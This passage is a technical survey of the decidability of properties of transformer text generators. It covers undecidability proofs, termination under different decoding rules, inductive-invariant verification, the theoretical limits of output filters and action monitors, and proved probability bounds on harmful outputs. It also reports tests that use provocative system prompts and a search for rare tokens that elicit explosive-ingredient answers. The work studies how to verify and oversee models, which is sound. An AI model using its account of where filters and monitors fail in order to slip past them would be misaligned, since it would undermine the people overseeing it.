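Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, extended this to questions where a yes answer can have up to any fixed number of proofs. Their enlarged circuit accepts a chosen number of inputs for each proof, for each pair of proofs, for each triple and so on. These numbers can be chosen so that the total falls on the correct side of a change however many proofs there are. They also showed that extending the result much further, to the class SPP, would have consequences that most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

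These results apply to text generators because a chain of thought can evaluate any circuit, one gate per token. They are only partly analogous to Rice's theorem, because they cover only claims about how many prompts lead to a given output. "The prompt 000 leads to X" is also a nontrivial claim about the function a circuit computes, but a single run decides it.

Similar theorems exist for finite systems that run repeatedly. An automata network is a finite set of components, each of which computes its next value from the current values of the others. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) describes a result that every claim about these networks that first-order logic can express, such as "some state leads to itself", is either trivial or is NP-hard or coNP-hard to check.

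Not all of these claims are equally hard to decide. *Complexity of Boolean automata networks under block-parallel update modes* (2024) considers networks whose components update in a certain fixed order. Deciding whether such a network ever gets from one given state to another is PSPACE-hard. Deciding whether two different states ever lead to the same next state is NP-complete, so it is probably easier.

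A question can also be easier to decide for a text generator than for a general automata network. One example is whether any full window leads to itself. If the window slides by one token per pass, only a window that repeats a single token can do this, so checking every candidate takes 100,000 passes with a vocabulary of 100,000. The corresponding question for automata networks is NP-complete.

### A fixed window and prompts of any length

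When a prompt doesn't fit into the window, whether the questions are decidable depends on the context manager. The queue manager that adds one token for each one it removes keeps the queue at the prompt's length, so the system's memory is proportional to that length. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the queue has at most $100{,}000^n$ possible contents. If X has not appeared after that many passes, it never will, so every question of the form "does this prompt lead to X?" is decidable with this manager.

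Whether *any* prompt leads to X is still undecidable. To prove this, we again use prompts that are meant to be complete records of a Turing machine's run. Suppose a machine *M* starts on a blank tape in state A, writes 1, moves right into state B, writes another 1, moves left and halts in state H. If we put the state's letter before the cell under the head and write ␣ for a blank, the record is

A␣␣ # 1B␣ # H11

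A system with linear memory can check whether such a record is correct. The first part must be a blank tape in the starting state, and the last must contain the halting state. To check that each part follows from the one before, the system compares the two cell by cell and marks each cell it has checked. Only cells next to the head can change, so each comparison involves a few symbols. The marks fit into the cells of the prompt, so the system needs no other memory that grows with the prompt.

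The system writes X if every check succeeds, and otherwise stops without writing it. So some prompt leads to X if and only if *M* halts. *Position* shows that a queue with a fixed window and fixed precision provides the linear memory this requires. The undecidability therefore comes from the unlimited choice of prompts, since the window and precision are both fixed.

The limit on memory still makes some questions easier. For a generator with unlimited memory, no algorithm can refute every false claim that the generator stops on every prompt. With linear memory, an algorithm can refute every such claim by testing one prompt after another, because it can recognise when a run has started to repeat, but it still can't confirm every true claim. The same applies to the claim that two generators agree on every prompt.

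A manager that replaces old text with a summary makes even these questions decidable, as long as the system can't return to the original text. Suppose a long prompt leads to X, and the same window occurs twice while the system is reading it. We can delete the part of the prompt that the system loaded in between, and everything afterwards happens as before. So if any prompt leads to X, there is one that does so without any window repeating while the system reads it. Since there are only finitely many windows, the checker only has to try prompts up to some maximum length. However, this limit also prevents the system from doing tasks such as comparing the two halves of a long text.

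### Removing the chain of thought

Asking about a single pass instead of the whole generation loop does not avoid the difficulty if the window is unlimited, because a single pass can also check such a record.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder with average-hard attention, whether it accepts at least one input. They record a Turing machine's run as a triangle of tiles, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. Each tile must match its neighbours, and a suitable set of tiles forces each row after the first to show the machine's tape one step after the row above. The input lists the rows one after another.

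The model's position vectors contain *i* and the sum 1 + 2 + … + *i*, from which two layers compute each tile's row and column. A third layer compares each tile with its neighbours, and a fourth checks whether any comparison failed. Log precision is enough for all of this.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem remains without these unusual position vectors or any others. Its model has two attention layers, and every position attends equally to the whole input. Equal scores give equal weights under both softmax and average-hard attention, so the proof covers both.

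Without position vectors, the model can't distinguish one order of the input from another, so it can only count and can't check a record. The proof therefore uses polynomial equations instead of Turing machines. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich settled Hilbert's tenth problem by completing the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

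The equation $x^2-2y^2=1$ has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2. The input *aaabb* represents this solution by the number of times each letter occurs. It has six positions, including an end marker.

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions. Every position now has the fractions of *a*'s, *b*'s and end markers, which are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.
2. A feed-forward layer keeps the fraction 3/6 at positions with an *a* and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. If *u* is the fraction and *v* is 1 at an *a* and 0 elsewhere, then max(0, *u* + *v* − 1) does this. The layer treats the other two fractions in the same way.
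3. The second attention layer averages again. Three of the six positions contain 3/6, so their average is 9/36, which is $x^2/n^2$ with *n* = 6. The other two averages are 4/36 and 1/36.
4. The last feed-forward layer computes

$$\frac{1-\lvert x^2-2y^2-1\rvert}{n^2}$$

The result here is 1/36. In general, it is positive if the letter counts solve the equation and zero or negative otherwise, because the two sides always differ by a whole number. The model accepts an input if the result is positive, so it accepts some input exactly when the equation has a solution.

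Equations of higher degree do not need more attention layers, because extra letters can stand for intermediate results. For example, to encode $x^3=8$, we let the number of *c*'s be *z* and require both $z=x^2$ and $zx=8$. The last layer subtracts the error in each equation from 1. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also prove that this result does not hold for models with only one attention layer.

#### Generators that read only backwards

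These two proofs concern encoders, but the problem is undecidable for text generators too. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) reports that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it recognises a trivial set of strings, and each of these counting programs translates into a softmax transformer.

The same paper describes a checker that often succeeds anyway. It translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and passes them to an existing verification tool, Kind2. In one experiment, a search procedure looked for a simpler version of each of 18 programs, and Kind2 had to prove that the two versions gave the same answer on strings of every length. This worked for 15 programs within a five-minute limit. The programs were small ones for textbook tasks, such as checking that brackets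 match, and far simpler than any language model.

### Fixing the precision

All these undecidability proofs for a single pass rely on numbers inside the model that need more digits as the input grows. With a fixed number of digits, the model can distinguish only a finite number of situations, and the question becomes decidable even with no limit on input length.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved this for encoders whose position vectors repeat after some number of tokens. If the model accepts a very long input, we can cut out stretches whose length is a multiple of that number, and the model still accepts what is left. So a model that accepts at least one input accepts one that is at most exponentially long in the size of the model, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. If the position vectors needn't repeat, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

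The problem is harder still for hard attention that attends only to earlier positions and picks the latest one when several match equally well. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that it is then EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it takes exponential memory in the worst case. Deciding whether two such models accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete. Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

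This is because a small model can reject every input except enormous ones. In the proof, the input is again a record of a machine's run, but now each tape cell comes with its address in binary. To check a cell, the model uses attention to find the most recent earlier entry with the same address, which records the same cell one step before. Addresses of *m* bits are enough for $2^m$ cells, and the model only has to be large enough to compare *m* bits.

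A machine with that much tape can count from zero up to the largest number that fits on it, which takes about $2^{2^m}$ steps, and the record has to include every step. For *m* = 10, the shortest input that such a model accepts has more than $10^{308}$ tokens. Anyone testing the model on inputs of realistic length would wrongly conclude that it accepts nothing, even though fixed precision guarantees that an algorithm eventually gives the right answer.

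Bergsträßer and colleagues built these models for the proof, and nobody has shown that training produces anything similar. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't contain such large counters and so might be easier to check. They leave the corresponding question for softmax attention with fixed precision to future work.

By comparison, the standard verification problem for ordinary feed-forward networks with a fixed number of inputs is NP-complete, and an annual competition tests tools for it. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that only a few works deal with verifying transformers and that general results on when such verification is decidable have yet to be explored.

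### Random sampling

With greedy decoding, a prompt either leads to X or it doesn't, but with random sampling we have to ask how probable X is. That probability can be easier or harder to determine depending on how the model ends its texts.

Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compare language models with probabilistic Turing machines, which choose at random among several possible steps and write their output on a separate tape. They argue that ordinary Turing machines are the wrong comparison because an ordinary Turing machine accepts or rejects a string, while a language model assigns a probability to every string.

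A language model with a chain of thought writes extra tokens that have no counterpart in a probabilistic Turing machine. Nowak and colleagues therefore delete these tokens from the finished text and look only at the probabilities of what remains. They prove that transformers with average-hard attention and unlimited chains of thought can then produce the same probabilities as any probabilistic Turing machine. The probabilities of all finite texts may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run never ends.

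An ordinary Turing machine is a probabilistic Turing machine in which one possible next step always has probability 1. A model can simulate such a machine and write X if the machine halts and never otherwise, so the probability of X is either 1 or 0. No algorithm can estimate this probability to within 0.4 for every model, because that would solve the halting problem.

But the construction requires some tokens to have a probability of exactly zero. Nowak and colleagues achieve this by replacing the final softmax with sparsemax, which can output zeros. An ordinary softmax with finite scores gives every token, including the end token, a positive probability at every step.

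#### When does generation stop?

A positive probability of stopping at each step does not guarantee that generation ever stops. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of recurrent networks. In the first, the probability of the end token starts at 0.5 and falls exponentially, to about 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, so generation stops with a probability of only about 0.70. In the second, the probability falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and generation stops with probability 1.

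The difference is whether the probabilities add up to a finite number. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model picks the end token at step *t* if it hasn't done so before. Du and colleagues prove that generation stops with probability 1 if and only if

$$p_t=1\ \text{for some } t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_1+p_2+p_3+\dots=\infty$$

In the second example the chance of reaching *k* tokens without stopping is 1/(*k* + 1). This goes to zero so slowly that the average length of a text is infinite, even though every text ends.

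Du and colleagues also prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers stop with probability 1 when every token remains available. Attention averages the vectors it reads, so it can't produce a vector outside their range, however many there are. Each layer therefore keeps the vectors within a fixed range, which bounds the scores for the next token. Softmax then gives the end token at least some fixed positive probability *p* at every step. The argument requires position vectors that stay within a fixed range, so it doesn't apply to constructions that use the position number *i* itself.

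*Why no AGI can be built with language models*, Logrus Global's notes on a May 2024 talk by Ryan Cotterell, goes further and concludes that no language model is Turing complete, because a language model is by definition a probability distribution over finite texts and so always stops. This is correct for that definition, but the definition excludes greedy decoding of a model that never picks the end token. In their result, published a month later, Nowak and colleagues, including Cotterell, allow the probabilities of finite texts to add up to less than 1. With that change, language models can match probabilistic Turing machines.

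#### Computing the probability of an output property

If the end token always has probability at least *p*, the probability that a text is still unfinished after *k* passes is at most

$$(1-p)^k$$

This lets an algorithm compute the probability of any property that it can check in a finished text, such as "contains X" or "has more than 50 words". The algorithm lists every text that ends within *k* passes and adds up the probabilities of the texts that have the property. The true probability can exceed this total by at most $(1-p)^k$.

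Suppose *p* is 0.001 and we accept an error of 0.01. Then *k* has to satisfy

$$0.999^k\le 0.01,\qquad k\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999}\approx 4{,}603$$

So it is enough to consider texts of up to about 4,600 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are about $10^{23{,}000}$ of them. Reducing the error to one in a million raises the limit only to about 13,800 tokens, but it raises the number of texts to about $10^{69{,}000}$.

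Random sampling can give a good estimate without listing all these texts. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 samples give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability with 99% confidence. The texts average at most 1,000 tokens, so the expected total is at most about 26.5 million tokens. But if X appears in only one text in a million, these samples will probably not contain it. The estimate would then be zero, which is within 0.01 of the true probability but doesn't show whether X can appear.

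The guaranteed value of *p* for a real model may also be tiny. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, softmax guarantees the end token a probability of only about $2\times10^{-14}$. For an error of 0.01, the limit would be about $2\times10^{14}$ tokens. Models normally end their texts much sooner, but the bound on the scores doesn't guarantee that they will.

The algorithm doesn't need to know *p*, because it can keep increasing *k* until the finished texts have a total probability of at least 0.99. If generation stops with probability 1, this happens eventually, even when the probability of the end token has no positive minimum. We only need *p* to know in advance how long the texts may have to be.

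#### What remains undecidable

An algorithm that can compute probabilities to any accuracy may still be unable to decide whether one is exactly zero. For example, suppose the property is "the Turing machine *M* halts within as many steps as this text has tokens". We can check this for any finished text by running *M* for that many steps. If the model can produce texts of every length, the property has positive probability exactly when *M* halts. No algorithm can decide whether every *M* halts, so none can decide in every case whether the probability is zero, even though an algorithm can compute it to a thousand decimal places.

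Under full softmax sampling, X always has a positive probability, so asking whether the output can contain X is trivial. It is more useful to ask whether the probability of X exceeds some threshold. We can answer that by computing the probability to enough digits, unless it equals the threshold exactly.

Sampling does not limit the prompt either. If prompts can be any length and precision grows with that length, it is still undecidable whether some prompt makes X the first output token with probability above one half, because a single pass is enough to check a record of a Turing machine's run.

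#### Decoding rules that remove the guarantee

Most practical decoding rules discard unlikely tokens, which may include the end token. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues constructed a model that stops with probability 1 when sampled from its full distribution but always ranks the end token last. The model never stops under a rule that always discards at least the lowest-ranked token.

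| Decoding rule | Does the end token keep a positive minimum probability? |
|---|---|
| Sample from all tokens | Yes, if the scores are bounded |
| Sample from all tokens at a lower temperature | Yes, but it can be much smaller |
| Greedy choice | No |
| Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts | No |
| Top-*k* sampling, which keeps the *k* most probable tokens | No |
| Nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a total probability such as 0.9 | No |
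| Top-*k* or nucleus sampling that never discards the end token | Yes, if the scores are bounded |

The software divides all scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Lowering the temperature increases the differences between scores. If scores lie between −10 and 10, halving the temperature lowers the guaranteed minimum probability from about $2\times10^{-14}$ to about $4\times10^{-23}$.

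Welleck and colleagues propose the repair in the last row of the table. Discarding tokens other than the end token can only increase the end token's share of the probability, so that share never falls below its minimum under full sampling. In their experiments with recurrent networks trained on Wikipedia text, the usual rules sometimes produced texts far longer than any in the training data, and the repaired versions prevented this.

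Their other repair changes the model so that the probability of the end token rises with every step. After *t* steps it is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, where ε is a constant that the designer chooses. Even greedy decoding must then stop, because it picks the end token once that token's probability exceeds one half. With ε = 0.001 this happens within 693 tokens. The repair thus caps the length of the text, so the model can no longer simulate every Turing machine.

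#### Exact probabilities with a fixed window

If the window size and the precision are fixed and the software keeps only the latest tokens, sampling becomes a random walk among finitely many possible window contents. The probability of stopping can then be found by solving a system of linear equations, even if the decoding rule discards the end token for some window contents.

Du and colleagues give a small example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, in which each choice depends only on the token before it. The model starts in the same situation as after an *a*. It writes another *a* with probability 0.7, writes *b* with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a *b*, it can only write more *b*'s. Let *s* be the probability that it ever stops. Then

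$$s=0.1+0.7\,s,\qquad s=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The model therefore runs forever with probability 2/3. In general, such a system stops with probability 1 if and only if it can still reach the end token from every window it can reach. The same method gives the exact probability that X ever appears, so we can decide whether that probability is zero or equals a given threshold. The method needs one equation per window, so a window of a million tokens can require up to $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ equations.

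## What can still be proved about a text generator?

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that answers correctly for every generator. It still allows a sound verifier, which never certifies a false claim but may answer "unknown". For the claim "this generator never writes X", a simple sound verifier runs the generator with greedy decoding for up to a million tokens. It answers "false" if X appears. It answers "true" if the text ends without X, or if the generator reads only a fixed window of recent tokens and the window's contents repeat, because the text then loops. Otherwise it answers "unknown". A verifier that always answers "unknown" is also sound, so in practice it matters how often a verifier can answer "true" or "false" about the systems people use.

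People can also look for a proof about one particular system. Amer and colleagues cite a verified operating-system kernel as an example. Finding such a proof may take great ingenuity, but a proof checker such as Lean can check it mechanically. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, and the checker confirms that each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

A third option is to build the system so that the property is easy to prove. If the decoding software sets the probability of X to zero before every choice, the generator never writes X, whatever its weights are. To ban a phrase, the software can track how much of the phrase the latest characters match and block any token that would complete it. The proof then only has to cover a few lines of ordinary code. But this works only for rules about the form of a text, so a generator that can't write a phrase may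 still paraphrase it.

### Inductive invariants

A proof that something never happens in an endless loop usually relies on an inductive invariant. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, describe the method for any system that moves from state to state. For a text generator that reads everything so far, the state is the text. To prove that the generator never reaches a bad state, we need a set of states *I* with these properties:

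- *I* contains the starting state.
- *I* is closed under one step, so a step from any state in *I* leads to a state in *I*.
- *I* contains no bad state.

By induction on the number of steps, the generator then stays inside *I* forever.

Every true claim of this kind has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states that the generator reaches. *Regular Model Checking Upside-Down* (Esparza, Raskin and Welzel, 2022) explains that this is the smallest inductive invariant, meaning that every other one contains it. It doesn't help by itself, because checking whether it contains a bad state is the original question. A useful invariant needs a description that lets us check all three properties. No algorithm can find such an invariant for every true claim, since we could then decide the halting problem by running the algorithm alongside the generator.

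### A generator that never writes c

Consider a generator with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, that starts from the prompt *a* and uses greedy decoding. One attention calculation gives every position the same score, so it returns the fraction *f* of tokens that are *a*'s. The final scores are:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| *a* | 1 if the last token is *b*, otherwise 0 |
| *b* | 1 if the last token is *a*, otherwise 0 |
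| *c* | 2 − 4*f* |

For the prompt, *f* is 1 and the scores are 0, 1 and −2, so the model writes *b*. For *ab*, *f* is ½ and the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so it writes *a*. The model seems to alternate forever, but no number of test runs can prove that it never writes *c*.

The obvious candidate for *I*, the set of all texts without a *c*, is not closed. It contains *bbbb*, which the generator never reaches. For *bbbb*, *f* is 0 and *c* has the highest score, 2.

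Adding the condition that the text has at least as many *a*'s as *b*'s doesn't make the set closed either. Under this condition, *f* is at least ½, so *c* scores at most 0 and cannot win. But the set contains *ba*, after which the model writes *b*, and *bab* has more *b*'s than *a*'s.

The set of texts that begin with *a* and strictly alternate between *a* and *b* does work:

1. It contains the prompt *a*.
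2. In every such text, the *a*'s equal the *b*'s in number or exceed them by one, so *f* ≥ ½ and *c* scores at most 0. If the last token is *a*, then *b* scores 1 and wins. If the last token is *b*, then *a* scores 1 and wins. The longer text still alternates.
3. No text in the set contains a *c*.

This proves the claim for texts of every length. The invariant is a stronger version of the claim that can be proved by induction, and finding it is often the hard part of such proofs.

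The example also shows why a sound verifier may return "unknown". If the verifier tracks only that *f* lies between 0 and 1, the best bound it can derive is that *c* scores at most 2, so it can't rule out *c* even though *c* never appears. The proof still holds with rounding as long as the computed *f* is never too low by ¼ or more, because *c* then still scores less than 1. For real hardware, someone would have to prove that bound on the error for texts of every length.

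### A true claim without a simple invariant

A finite automaton can recognise the alternating texts, because it only has to store the last token. Some other true claims have no inductive invariant that a finite automaton can recognise.

Suppose the prompt consists of any number of *a*'s. The generator writes *b* while there are fewer *b*'s than *a*'s, and the end token when the numbers are equal. If there were ever more *b*'s than *a*'s, it would write *c*. For *aaa*, it writes *bbb* and stops. It doesn't write *c* for any of these prompts.

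Suppose an automaton with *k* states recognises an inductive invariant for this claim. Among the prompts with 1 to *k* + 1 *a*'s, two must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with *i* and *j* *a*'s, with *i* < *j*. The automaton accepts *j* *a*'s followed by *j* *b*'s, because the generator reaches this text. It must then also accept *i* *a*'s followed by *j* *b*'s. But this text has more *b*'s than *a*'s, so the generator writes *c* next, and the set of accepted texts can't be both closed and free of bad states.

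In a language that can compare counts, such as C-RASP, the invariant can be written in one line: the text has no *c* and at most as many *b*'s as *a*'s. A verifier may therefore succeed or fail depending on the language in which it searches for invariants.

Restricting that language can make the search decidable. Esparza and colleagues study systems whose states are words that never change length, and whose steps a finite automaton can check by reading the old and new words side by side. A fixed-window generator fits this description if it drops its oldest token each time it adds a new one. Whether such a system can reach a bad state from any of its starting words is undecidable in general.

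For each word length, the restricted invariants consist of at most *b* conditions, such as "position 2 holds an *x* or position 4 holds a *y*". For every fixed *b*, an algorithm can determine whether all such invariants together exclude every bad state. It may need exponential memory, but for *b* = 1 the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the invariants don't exclude every bad state, the answer is "unknown", and a larger *b* might still succeed. In experiments, one condition per length was enough to prove useful safety properties of many systems. *Computing Inductive Invariants of Regular Abstraction Frameworks* (2024) extends the method to other restricted languages, still using at most exponential memory.

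### Growing text and fixed memory

Invariants are easier to handle when the state has a fixed size, as it does in a recurrent network. Jacoby and colleagues give an example with a single memory value *m*, which starts at 0. At each step, the network reads a number *x* between −3 and 3, replaces *m* with max(0, *m* + *x*) and outputs the result. They want to prove that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

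One way to prove this is to unroll the network into five connected copies and verify them as one large network, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of copies. The invariant "after *t* steps, *m* is at most 3*t*" avoids this growth, because checking it requires one copy of the network with an extra input for *t*. The invariant holds at the start, and each step adds at most 3, so the output is at most 15 after five steps.

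Their tool generates bounds of this form and passes them to an existing verifier for feed-forward networks. If a bound fails, the tool adjusts it and tries again. On speaker recognition networks, this method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

A transformer's state is the whole text, which grows by one token with each pass. The invariant must therefore describe texts of every length, and attention may combine information from anywhere in them. Even checking a proposed invariant can be undecidable. For example, the set of texts without a *c* is closed exactly when the transformer never adds *c* to such a text. If the prompt may have any length and the precision grows with it, no algorithm can decide this for every transformer, because a single pass can check a record of a Turing machine's run. For the recurrent network, the corresponding check involves a fixed number of inputs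 and is in NP.

Checking a formal proof is still decidable, because the proof must include an argument that the set is closed, and the checker only has to follow it. In the example with three tokens, that argument was that *f* is at least ½. Closure is also decidable when finite automata describe both the set and the system's steps. *Regular Model Checking with Regular Relations* (2019) shows that polynomial memory is then enough for the check.

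Fixed precision can limit a transformer to a finite memory, even as its text grows. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* that if a transformer has fixed-precision softmax attention and no position vectors, its generated text either ends or eventually repeats a block of distinct tokens forever. For example, such a model can repeat *ab* forever but not *aab*.

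The reason is that the model can extract only finitely many facts like "this has occurred earlier in the output", and each can change from false to true but never back. Once these facts have stopped changing, the next token depends only on the last one, so the text repeats as soon as a token recurs. The theorem is about models in which one part reads the prompt and another writes the output, but Ahvonen and colleagues note that a similar argument covers ordinary text generators. They leave position vectors, which nearly all practical models have in some form, to future work.

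Software can also keep the state small by discarding the text after every decision. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) let language models play small games in which each prompt describes only the current state of the game. Their tool fixes the random seed and prompts the language model for a move in every state it can reach. It then passes the resulting map of states and moves to a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

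The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one game, the player crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. Four of the models fell into a hole with a probability of at least 96%, compared with 18% for a small network trained on the game. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of exactly zero, but it could reach only four squares. This would happen if it always answered "up" and slid along the top row. The proof that it never falls into a hole is valid, but it can never win either, because the goal is at least six moves away.

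The largest map the tool completed had 691 states, for a stock-trading game. Maps of this size are possible only because the model has no memory between moves. If its input also included its earlier moves, every history would count as a separate state.

### Filters around the generator

A company can also check each finished text before anyone sees it, without verifying the generator. Amer and colleagues showed that an error-free filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden.

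In their model, a generator *G* takes a prompt *u* and a random seed *r*, always stops, and outputs a text *G*(*u*, *r*). They assume that every finite text is the output for some prompt and seed. The filter reads the prompt and the output, then blocks the output or lets it pass. Let *B* be the set of forbidden texts.

If an algorithm decides *B*, the filter can simply run it on each output. For the other direction, suppose we have a perfect filter and want to know whether some text *w* is forbidden:

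1. Go through all pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order and run *G* on each.
2. Stop at the first pair for which *G* outputs *w*. Such a pair exists by assumption, and every run of *G* ends, so the search ends too.
3. Give the filter that prompt and *w*. Its verdict is correct, because *w* is a possible output for this prompt.

This procedure decides *B*, so *B* is decidable. The search is necessary because the filter only has to be right about outputs the generator can produce for the given prompt.

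In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to output policies and concluded that no algorithm can decide which outputs are permissible when the outputs describe programs. The new theorem covers every policy and also shows when a perfect filter exists.

For an undecidable policy, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A generator built to write only permitted texts has a similar limitation. Suppose the policy permits only programs that never delete a file. We can list everything a generator could write by running it on every prompt and seed. If it wrote only permitted programs and missed just finitely many, we could add those to get a list of all permitted programs. But no algorithm can list them all, because we could then use it to confirm that a program never deletes a file whenever that is true. The generator must therefore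 miss infinitely many permitted programs.

Whether a filter enforces a policy can be undecidable even if the policy is simple. Suppose a policy forbids every text containing a certain word, and a filter passes a text of *n* tokens exactly when a Turing machine *M* halts within *n* steps. If *M* never halts, the filter blocks everything, including every forbidden text. If *M* halts, the filter passes every sufficiently long text, including some with the forbidden word. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every filter, whether it blocks everything it should. A company can still write a straightforward filter and prove that one correct.

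#### What the theorem leaves open

Even for an undecidable policy, a filter can be right almost all the time. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of texts has a total probability above 99.9%. A filter that stores the correct verdict for each of these texts and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, but when the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can compute the verdicts for every finite set.

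A low average error in ordinary use is less reassuring if the filter sometimes passes forbidden texts, because an attacker can search for prompts that make this happen.

The theorem does not apply to outputs with a maximum length, because the forbidden texts are then finite in number and a table of them gives a perfect filter. If a policy is undecidable, no algorithm can take any maximum length and construct the right filter for it, since we could use that algorithm to decide the policy. A small, fast filter may still exist for a particular length, but Amer and colleagues don't prove this either way.

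### Watching actions instead of texts

If the generator's output is a program or a series of commands, a software monitor can check each action just before it happens and stop the run. The policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. A perfect monitor stops a run exactly when the next action would make its sequence forbidden.

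A perfect monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, the monitor can run it before each action. Conversely, we can use a perfect monitor to test any finite sequence by submitting its actions to the monitor one by one, because the monitor lets the whole sequence through exactly when it is permitted.

This condition is much easier to meet than the one for filters. To enforce a ban on deleting files, the monitor only has to recognise a deletion when it is the next action. It must check every action and be able to block a deletion in time. It gives no advance warning, so it may interrupt a long task halfway through.

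The monitor loses this advantage when the forbidden act is sending a text. For example, a policy might forbid sending anyone a program that would delete files. The monitor can inspect the message before it is sent, but it must then determine whether the program inside would delete files, which is the filter's problem again. Another monitor on the computer where the recipient runs the program can stop the deletion.

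### Proved bounds for existing models

Several recent tools prove bounds on what existing language models write in short responses. They treat generation as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The tree is too large to search completely, but a few paths often account for most of the probability.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMChecker, an early version of this approach. LLMChecker keeps only the most probable tokens at each step and applies a model checker to the smaller tree of possible outputs. The result holds for this restricted generator, not for the model with all its tokens.

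In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of an acceptable response from the full model by counting every unexplored branch as undecided. Their verifier repeatedly picks the most probable unfinished text and runs one pass to obtain the probabilities of all its continuations. When a response is complete, a fixed test decides whether it is acceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the unacceptable ones 0.12, the remaining 0.33 is undecided, so the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.55 and 0.88.

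The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and more passes can only tighten them. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of search resolves every text above a given probability in fewer passes.

The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with a system prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as "safe" if the verifier proves that acceptable responses have a total probability of at least 90%, "risky" if it proves that the total is lower, and "open" if it proves neither. The table gives the number of prompts with each verdict, out of 300 per task, for responses of up to 32 tokens.

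| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

One prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a verifier that draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it has seen. This verifier is also sound, but it keeps drawing the same common responses. For Gemma and toxic text, it proved 52 prompts risky, while the other verifier proved 281.

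A prompt counts as "safe" here even if it produces an unacceptable response up to 10% of the time. The verdicts also rely on a trained classifier to identify toxic output and on pattern-matching rules to identify insecure output, so any mistakes these make carry over into the proofs. The proofs cover only the tested prompts and sampling at temperature 1.

The method can also support claims about a larger set of prompts from a random sample of it. In a third task, the models had to avoid revealing email addresses from a leaked collection. For each model, at least 42% of the prompts in the full set had a more than 10% chance of making it reveal an address, with 95% confidence. This result extends proved bounds for individual prompts to the full set by statistical inference.

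Very rare responses require a different search. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses of up to 128 tokens, favouring texts whose internal vectors resemble those of known harmful responses. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. If the resemblance is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound remains correct.

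In one test, they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any response that named one of three chemicals as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no such response. The guided search found a rare opening token after which the model named the chemicals. This proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ when the model sampled at temperature 1 from the ten most probable tokens at each step. For Llama 3.2 3B and a similar request, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million.

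These numbers prove that the model can give a harmful response but give little information about how often it does. For Phi-4, the samples gave an upper bound of 26% on the probability, with 95% confidence, and this is about thirteen orders of magnitude above the proved minimum. A lower bound on the probability of harm also can't show that a prompt is safe, however long the search runs.

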